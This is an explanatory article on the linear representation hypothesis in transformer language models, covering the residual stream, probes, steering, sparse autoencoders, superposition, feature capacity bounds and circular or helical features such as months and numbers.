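# The linear representation hypothesis in transformers, and how features are added at different layers

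## What are the residual stream and in-context learning?

A transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numerals, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the properties a model represents, such as "the answer is odd", correspond to directions in the space of these vectors.

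In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. It is a useful test case for the linear representation hypothesis because the model has to compute a representation of the task while it runs.

### One token's path through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer first looks up a vector for each token. The embedding matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the row for "is" becomes the starting vector at the last position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out the residual-stream view of transformers, says such vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Older models also added a vector for the token's position at this point. Current models typically add position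 information later, inside the attention computation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each block receives a normalised copy of the stream. To make this copy, the network subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that some models, including Llama 2, don't subtract the mean, and divide by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. Either way, the block's input depends mostly on the vector's direction and very little on its length.

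Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The block consists of several heads working in parallel. At the position of "is", a head computes a query vector from the stream. At that position and every earlier one it also computes a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with each key, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the full width of the stream:

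head output at position i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O

Here x_j is the (normalised) stream at position j, a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and W_V and W_O determine what gets moved. If "France" receives most of the weight, the vector at "is" then carries information about France. The attention layer sums the outputs of all its heads.

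The MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long as the stream vector, and applies a non-linear function to each number. The entries of this list are the neurons. The MLP then multiplies the list by another matrix to return to the original length. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, so the MLP adds to the stream a sum of these vectors, weighted by the neurons' activations.

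After the last layer, the network normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A model that has learned the relevant geography gives "Paris" the highest probability.

### The residual stream as a sum

Write h_l for the stream at one position just before layer l. The layer's effect is

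h_(l+1) = h_l + Attn_l(h_l) + MLP_l(h_l + Attn_l(h_l))

or, for short, the old stream plus attention plus MLP. The attention output appears inside the MLP term because the MLP runs second. (The notation leaves out the normalisation, and also the fact that attention depends on the streams at earlier positions.) Now substitute the equation into itself, from the first layer to the last of L layers:

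h_L = h_0 + Attn_0 + MLP_0 + Attn_1 + MLP_1 + … + Attn_(L−1) + MLP_(L−1)

The final residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the output of every block. A vector added at layer 3 is still a term in the sum at layer 30, and a later layer can remove it only by adding its negative. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so if we treat the scaling factor of the last normalisation as fixed, the score for a token such as "Paris" is also a sum of contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP.

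The residual stream is a sum by construction, but it is not a linear function of the input, because each term is a non-linear function of the stream so far. Attention weights go through a softmax, neurons go through their activation function, and normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the vector. Changing an early term may change all the later ones. The additive structure therefore doesn't establish whether the stream is linear in any stronger sense.

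*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that adding updates with a fixed coefficient of one makes the stream grow with depth, so each new update is smaller relative to what has already accumulated. Because blocks work on a normalised copy of the stream, this growth also shrinks older terms in their input. For example, a vector of fixed length from layer 2 makes up less and less of the input to later blocks.

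Some newer models change this design. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams per token, with learned weights that combine the streams into each block's input and distribute its output back among them. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models use a simplified version in which the streams do not mix directly. Attention residuals, reviewed in *Loopback Transformer* (2026), replace the fixed coefficients of one in the residual sum with learned weights that depend on the content. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) caution in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Results from single-stream models may therefore need to be rechecked in the newer ones.

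### Directions, dot products and subspaces

Suppose a residual stream had only two dimensions and its current value was h = (3, 4). The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The direction u = (0.6, 0.8) has length one, and its dot product with h is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so h extends 5 units along u. The direction v = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular (orthogonal) to u, and its dot product with h is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If u stood for "the answer is odd" and v for "the answer is large", h would carry a strong signal for odd and none for large.

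If a later layer adds 2v, which is (1.6, −1.2), the stream moves to (4.6, 2.8). Its dot product with v is now 2, and its dot product with u is still 5, so adding the new information has not changed the old. If the layer had added (2, 0) instead, which is not orthogonal to u, the dot product with u would have risen from 5 to 6.2, although nothing about oddness had changed.

A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. The multiples of u form a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace. In a real model, an attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so everything it adds to the much wider residual stream lies in a subspace with at most that many dimensions. Two heads can write to separate subspaces without interacting.

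Features are described as directions in the residual stream, rather than as individual numbers in the vector, because the architecture gives no individual number a special role. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

### Four ways to study activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. To probe for sentiment, for example, they would collect activations from positive and negative sentences and fit a boundary between the two groups. The probe's direction is perpendicular to that boundary. High accuracy on new sentences shows that a linear rule can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI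 from the Inside* that plain probes identify what is decodable, and that a causal claim needs an intervention along the direction found.

Steering is one such intervention. The experimenter adds a multiple of some vector to the activations while the model runs and observes the output. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to reverse the sentiment of the generated text. Success shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not whether the model relies on it without the intervention. A vector that mixes several concepts will also change several things at once.

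Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, researchers add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restore clean activations at one layer and position at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. This shows where the relevant information is and that it has a causal effect. But patching the whole vector transfers everything stored in it, so it cannot by itself identify the direction responsible. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the results also vary with the prompts, the size of the patched component and the measure of success. Later components sometimes compensate for a disturbance, which can make an important part look unnecessary.

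Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so they can find features nobody thought to look for. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. The dictionary is this large because of superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. The reconstruction is never exact, and Ferrando and colleagues report evidence that the errors shift a model's predictions much more than random noise does. An SAE also expresses every activation as a sum of directions whether or not the model works that way, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

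### In-context learning and induction heads

Here is a prompt that calls for in-context learning:

4 → 11  
10 → 23  
7 → 17  
12 →

The rule is y = 2x + 3 and the right continuation is 27, but the prompt doesn't include the rule. The first pair would also fit y = x + 7 or y = 3x − 1, and the second pair rules both out. A model could predict some properties of the answer without the full rule, namely that it is a number, that it is odd, and that it is larger than the input. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) study the simpler family of rules "add k to the input". They divide the model's job into extracting a signal from each example, aggregating the signals into a rule, and applying the rule to the new input.

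In-context learning also has a broader sense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the fact that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones, and measures this by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. The narrower sense, learning a task from a handful of examples, is also called few-shot learning.

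The best-known mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". More generally, after a sequence of the form A B … A, it raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are.

In the small models where Elhage and colleagues first worked this out, the job takes two heads in different layers:

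1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the stream at the next position. The vector at "sat" now contains, besides "sat" itself, a trace of the fact that "cat" came before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current token, "cat". The query matches the trace at "sat", so the head puts its attention there and copies "sat" forward as the prediction.

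A one-layer model cannot do this, since the second head depends on something the first has already added to the stream.

Literal copying can't solve the number prompt, because 27 doesn't appear in it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models have looser versions of the same circuit, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones, and that these account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was correlational. In-context learning, which they defined broadly, improved abruptly at the same point in training that induction heads formed.

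Later work has weakened that proposal for few-shot learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact encoding of the task, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. On the broader measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three other models.

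The two mechanisms are related, though. Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training and saw many change from induction heads into function-vector heads, but none change the other way.

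## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Researchers mean several different things by the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). It can be a claim about all features (properties that the network tracks) or only some, and about how a network stores information or how later layers retrieve it. Some versions have good evidence, and at least one is probably false.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

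In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found a regularity in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, a type of language model older than the transformer. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The same vector seemed to represent the difference in gender between many pairs of words.

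The regularity was less consistent than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on some analogy tests but less than 30% on a larger one.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general hypothesis about neural networks and split it into two properties. Decomposability means that you can describe activations in terms of features that you can understand independently of each other. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction. They expected linearity because a neuron takes a dot product with its input before it applies a non-linear function, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. A feature in another format would take extra layers to extract. They also suggested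 that directions help a network generalise, since what it learns about a direction in one context carries over to others.

The name caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The word "feature" has been harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to properties that people understand could exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered but chemists had not. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

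### Addition and scaling

As an equation, the hypothesis is

h(x) = a_1(x) · v_1 + a_2(x) · v_2 + … + a_m(x) · v_m + r(x)

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x, v_i is the fixed direction of feature i, and a_i(x) is the feature's strength on that input. The remainder r(x) is whatever the features don't account for. The 2022 definition has no remainder, but decompositions of real activations always leave one. Only the step from the strengths to the activation vector is linear. The strengths themselves may be complicated, non-linear functions of the input. For example, a model needs substantial computation to establish that the answer to a number prompt is odd.

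Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, revisited the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that it had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers mathematical linearity the deeper of the two, and describes it with two properties:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate vectors.
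- Intensity as scaling: a stronger or weaker version of a feature is a longer or shorter version of the same vector.

Suppose a model represents whether a number is odd and whether it is large. Addition implies that the step from "large even" to "large odd" is the same as the step from "small even" to "small odd", so the four combinations form a parallelogram. The step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman" in the same way. Scaling matters less for oddness, because a number is either odd or it isn't, although the length of the vector might track the model's confidence. It is a stronger constraint for a property with degrees, such as how positive a film review is.

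Now suppose the four combinations sit at these points instead:

- small even: (0, 0)
- small odd: (0, 1)
- large even: (1, 1)
- large odd: (1, 0)

The step from even to odd is now (0, 1) for small numbers and (0, −1) for large ones, so oddness has no fixed direction, and no straight line separates the odd points from the even ones. But the second coordinate is 1 for small odd and large even numbers, and 0 for small even and large odd ones. If we count that strange property as a feature, the representation is linear.

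Something similar happened with a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones in its activations were only 62–75% accurate. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes to tell "my disc" (one belonging to the player about to move) from "your disc", and these reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as oddness in the example depends on both coordinates. So whether the board state counts as linearly represented depends on which description of it you test.

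The equation doesn't determine the list of features either. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a model that has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and represents each of the nine coloured shapes as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A large enough sparse autoencoder could instead learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape. Both sets of directions reconstruct the activations, but only the set of six shows how the model builds them.

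### All features or some features

Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also distinguished two versions of the hypothesis that people had often treated as one. The weak version is that networks represent "some or many" of their features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all, or the vast majority, this way. Smith considered the weak version well supported but the strong version speculative, because examples of linear features, however many, are weak evidence about the features nobody has found.

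One proposal for checking whether a model is safe is to list all its features and look for dangerous ones. This works only if the list is complete, which requires the strong version of the hypothesis, and if people can interpret each feature, which is a further assumption.

Smith's main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can follow a rule without representing it explicitly. For example, a chess program that always moves its knights legally may have no vector for "knights move in an L-shape". The behavior could come from many small mechanisms, none of which represents the rule. In that case, no search method would find a direction for it.

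In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that existing techniques can't distinguish a model with non-linear features from one whose features are all linear but partly incomprehensible to humans. Smith replied that a structure that clearly has a function in the network, but is hard to describe as separate directions, would count against the strong version. As an example, he cited *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which reports circular representations of the days of the week. This is good evidence against a strong version in which every feature is one-dimensional, but much weaker evidence against Olah's version, which permits features with several dimensions as long as they add and scale.

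Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and called the essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He also conceded that his evidence for the weak version was only that researchers can often find linear examples. This is not enough to show that most features are linear.

### Word pairs, probes and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a formal treatment. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Lee and colleagues list three claims that one can make about such a concept:

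- Subspace: the differences between the members of all the pairs lie in one shared subspace (in the simplest case, along one line).
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Intervention: adding a steering vector changes the concept.

It isn't obvious that these go together, because they involve different vectors. The score of a possible next token y is the dot product λ(x) · γ(y), where the context vector λ(x) is the normalised final residual stream and the token vector γ(y) comes from the unembedding matrix. The difference between "king" and "queen" is a difference between token vectors, but a steering vector has to be added to the context vector, so the same vector won't necessarily work for both.

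Whether two context vectors are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve the first coordinate of every token vector. All the scores stay the same, so the model's predictions do too. But the context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. We therefore can't use the predictions to determine which context vectors are "really" perpendicular.

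*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. Choose any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ_0, and define new vectors

ℓ(x) = A^(−T) λ(x)  and  g(y) = A (γ(y) − γ_0)

where A^(−T) is the inverse of A, transposed. Multiplying out gives

ℓ(x) · g(y) = λ(x) · γ(y) − λ(x) · γ_0

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect the probabilities. Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, you can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to "roi" without changing the gender. The causal inner product puts token vectors and context vectors in one space, where the subspace, measurement and intervention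 claims are all about the same direction. Adding that direction to the context vector changes the probabilities for the target concept but not for concepts causally separable from it.

Park and colleagues found such directions in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, including male to female, English to French, and country to capital. It is less clear how much we can conclude from the perpendicularity. Lee and colleagues cite work by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, who pointed out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening (rescaling the data so that it varies equally in every direction) can produce the same effect without any causal separability.

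The approach is narrower than the name suggests. Many features have no natural counterfactual partner; it is hard to say, for instance, what the opposite of the Golden Gate Bridge would be. The proofs also apply only to the last layer, where the model multiplies the context vector by the token vectors.

### Superposition

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If features had to be perpendicular, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 of them, which seems far too few for everything a language model can write about. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Superposition uses these extra directions, and it is compatible with the equation above, which does not limit the number of features m.

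Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features differed in importance, and the researchers varied how often each one was active. Each network ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

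The pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of about 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a dot product of about −0.81. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. These false readings for inactive features are called interference. A ReLU removes the negative ones, and a threshold of, for example, 0.5 removes the rest.

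If two non-neighbouring features are active at once, the readout is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each of them and 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. The threshold then selects the inactive feature and misses the two active ones. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which uses the same kind of toy model, identifies positive overlaps as the harmful ones because they corrupt the reconstruction.

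Two dimensions are an extreme case. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so many more features can be active before the errors become serious. Elhage and colleagues said they didn't know how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

### Reading a feature is a separate matter from writing it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that linear representation doesn't guarantee linear access. Elhage and colleagues had argued that linear representation makes features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues use linear representation to mean that the activation is a sum of write directions v_i, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear access means that each feature also has a read direction w_i, whose dot product with the activation recovers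 the feature's strength to within some error ε.

Putting the sum into the dot product (and leaving out the remainder) gives

w_i · h = a_i (w_i · v_i) + Σ_(j≠i) a_j (w_i · v_j)

For an accurate reading, w_i · v_i must be close to 1 and w_i · v_j must be close to 0 for every other feature j. Each read direction must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the other features' write directions, but the write directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

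In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, adding (2, 0) to the stream (3, 4) changed the reading of "odd" along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the added vector stands for "large". If a later layer reads oddness with (0, 1.25) instead, it gets 5 both before and after the addition, because (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to (2, 0). The dot product of (0, 1.25) with (0.6, 0.8) is 1. Reading "large" with (1, −0.75) after the addition gives 2, with no interference from oddness.

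Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of this. They take a set of almost perpendicular unit vectors c_i and two more, p and q, that are almost perpendicular to them and to each other. They write each feature with c_i + 3p and read it with c_i + 3q. All the write directions point nearly the same way, with cosines of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3p. The read directions are just as similar to each other because they share 3q. Yet each feature's read and write directions have a cosine of only about 0.1. The readings still work if the overlaps among the original vectors are small enough, since the read directions are almost perpendicular to p.

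When a feature's read and write directions differ, exact readings require longer vectors. If all read and write vectors have length 1 and the readings are exact, each feature's read and write directions must coincide, and different features must be perpendicular. In a real model, vector lengths vary, so a feature may have no single "true" direction. This also explains why the two sets of vectors learned by a sparse autoencoder needn't match. The set that detects features contains read directions, and the set that reconstructs the activation contains write directions.

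### How many features fit

Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. How many dimensions d does a layer need? Garg and colleagues prove two bounds for the case in which every feature must have a linear reading with an error below ε:

enough: d on the order of k² log m

necessary: d on the order of (k² / log k) · log(m/k)

The constants depend on ε. If any method of decoding is allowed, d on the order of k log(m/k) is enough, by a classic result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder in that result finds the combination of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activation. This recovers the strengths exactly, but it requires solving an optimisation problem, which a single dot product cannot do. Requiring linear access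 raises the d needed from roughly k to roughly k².

One way to derive the k² is to give each feature a single random direction, with every entry either 1/√d or −1/√d, for both writing and reading. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, the overlaps of k active features all shift a reading the same way, so each overlap has to stay below ε/k, which requires d to be at least on the order of k²/ε². The factor log m comes from keeping all pairs of features below that limit at the same time.

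No other arrangement of directions can do much better. The dot products of all read directions with all write directions form an m × m table with entries near 1 on the diagonal. The table's rank is at most d, and a low-rank table with such a diagonal cannot have tiny entries everywhere else. Garg and colleagues show that if d is too small, some feature must receive interference of the same sign from k others. When those k are active together, the error exceeds ε. Even if a bias and a standard activation function such as ReLU are applied to the readings, d must still grow almost quadratically with k.

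Their proof contains an explicit formula for the random construction:

d = (2k² / ε²) · (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

where δ is the accepted probability that the random choice of directions fails. Take a million features, ten active at a time, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. With ε = 0.5, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 classifies every on/off feature correctly. The formula gives

d = 800 × (27.6 + 4.6) ≈ 25,800

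which is about the width of the largest residual streams. Going from a million features to a billion raises d to only about 36,800. Allowing twenty active features instead of ten raises it to about 103,000. Capacity is therefore much more sensitive to how many features are active than to how many exist. For comparison, the expression k ln(m/k) from compressed sensing comes to about 115 in the original case, and k² ln m to about 1,380, before the constants.

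These are worst-case figures, which require every combination of k features to be readable. In a typical combination, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so fewer dimensions could be enough if occasional errors are acceptable. The theorems also don't show that trained models come anywhere near this capacity. And a layer can't use everything accessible to it, because each of its neurons reads along one direction. Even if a million features are available, a layer with 100,000 neurons can take only 100,000 linear readings.

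### Making the hypothesis falsifiable

Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version of the LRH, which most papers rely on, deserves to be called a hypothesis, because no experiment can refute it. If someone finds a non-linear feature, a defender can reply that the weak version only claims that some features are linear. A counterexample could refute the strong version.

Positive results don't generalise well either. Two studies of "gender" may examine different things, such as whether a direction turns "king" into "queen" and whether sentences about nurses show gender bias. Evidence from one model may not hold for its successor. Results also vary within a single model. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, which found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings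 such as company and chief executive.

Many papers cite the hypothesis as a reason to use linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. If the hypothesis is false for a given feature and layer, the measurements are still valid, but a non-linear method might have found more.

Their remedy is to state the claim for one model, one location in the model, one feature and one data distribution at a time, and to specify a measure of error and how much error is acceptable. For the number prompts, an experiment could disprove a claim such as "A linear probe on this model's residual stream after layer 12, at the last token, can classify the answer as odd or even with at most 5% errors on prompts with three examples of a rule y = ax + b."

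Lee and colleagues also build the gap between probing and intervention into the definition by distinguishing between forming a representation and using it. The claim about layer 12 is about formation. To test use, researchers would change the activation along the "odd" direction and check whether a model that was about to answer 27 now gives an even number. They would have to decide in advance whether any even number counts or whether the answer should also stay close to 27.

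In a well-known case, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for the bridge. These observations concern which inputs produce the feature. The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This showed that the direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary text, because the value was so far outside the normal range.

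The definition of formation, however, requires only that a linear probe succeed, so in Garg and colleagues' terms it covers access but not representation. A probe could read oddness perfectly from activations that are not sums of feature vectors. Addition and scaling therefore need separate tests, such as checking whether the steps between combinations of features form parallelograms.

### Which changes of coordinates should count

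Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a precise claim needs one more ingredient. It has to say when two sets of activations count as the same representation in different coordinates. Mathematicians describe such a set of permitted changes as a group. The larger the group, the fewer properties survive every change in it:

| Changes that count as mere redescription | What a claim can refer to |
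|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Number of dimensions of a subspace; whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also angles and cosines |
| Isometry: rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

The choice of geometry matters when researchers compare probes with steering vectors. Suppose both are (1, 1), and we again double the first coordinate of every activation. The steering vector is a difference between activations, so it becomes (2, 1). The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two vectors were identical, but now their cosine is 0.8. A rotation would have turned both in the same way. Whether a probe and a steering vector point in the same direction therefore depends on the geometry we choose.

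The architecture limits that choice. Attention compares queries with keys through dot products, so we could stretch all the keys of a head and shrink its queries to match without changing what the model computes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the function the model computes does not determine the angles between keys. Rescaling the keys and queries this way does not affect the residual stream, so the angles there stay the same. Rotating the whole stream also preserves angles and lengths.

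The meaning of "direction" can shift within a single study. Yao and colleagues give the example of Andy Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then used this vector in two experiments. In one, they added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In the other, they removed the activations' component along the vector, so only the line it lies on mattered. Both experiments worked and were used as evidence for a single "refusal direction", but they tested different claims.

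Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one particular set of trained weights are facts about the model people actually use. But they argue that anyone making a more general claim about such angles must first show that they stay the same when the model is trained again from a different random start.

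## Are some features circles or curves and not single directions?

Several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around a circle. These are the best-known counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single direction. Models also represent numbers along a helix, and some small recurrent networks encode sequences using vector length instead of direction. These cases conflict with the linear representation hypothesis to very different degrees.

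### Adding months on a circle

Number the months from 1 to 12 and place month m at the point

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

January is then at 30°, August at 240° and December at 360°. Moving k months forward is a rotation by 30k degrees, which takes a point (c, s) to

(c · cos 30k° − s · sin 30k°, s · cos 30k° + c · sin 30k°)

August is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87). Adding six months rotates this point by 180°, which reverses both signs and gives (0.5, 0.87), the position of February. The wrap from December to January needs no extra step, because 420° and 60° are the same angle.

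No single direction can replace the circle. Along the first axis, February and October both have the value 0.5. A direction tilted by 7.5° gives each month a different value, but it puts them out of calendar order: December, January, November, February, October and so on. No fixed vector represents "one month later" either, since the step from January to February is (−0.37, 0.37) and the step from July to August is (0.37, −0.37).

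Accurate linear probes for individual months don't rule out a circle, because a single direction is enough to separate one month from the rest. If a read direction points at August, the projection onto it is 1 for August, 0.87 for July and September, and lower for the other months, so a threshold of 0.9 picks out August.

### Circles in language models

A feature with two dimensions isn't automatically a counterexample, since it may be two simpler features side by side. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

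- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The parts are never active together. Separate directions for each breed of dog would be an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores to measure how reducible a feature is. One is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit inside a narrow band, since a dense band suggests that the plane contains a simpler feature.

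To find candidates, they grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B, a larger model from 2023, also had circles for weekdays and months. The weekday result in GPT-2 was not clear-cut, however. The activations clustered at seven corners instead of filling the circle, so almost half the points fell in a narrow band.

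Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 10 correctly, so a model can have this geometry without being able to calculate with it.

For the intervention, they trained a linear probe to map activations at the month's token to points on a circle. They then moved the point to a different month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. On Mistral's weekday task, they also tried points at many angles and distances from the centre, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. These results are good evidence that the models read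 the starting day or month from the circle, but they don't show that the models find the answer by rotating the circle.

The circle could also arise for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces a circle in word embeddings. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence in which two months occur together.

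### Numbers on a helix

The last digits of whole numbers repeat every ten, though the numbers themselves don't wrap around as months do. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) models the residual stream at a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(360°a/T) and sin(360°a/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle is a helix, or spiral, so the paper calls this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

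The period-2 circle is a special case that collapses to a line, because for whole numbers its sine is always zero and its cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. "The number is odd" is therefore an ordinary one-dimensional feature within the helix.

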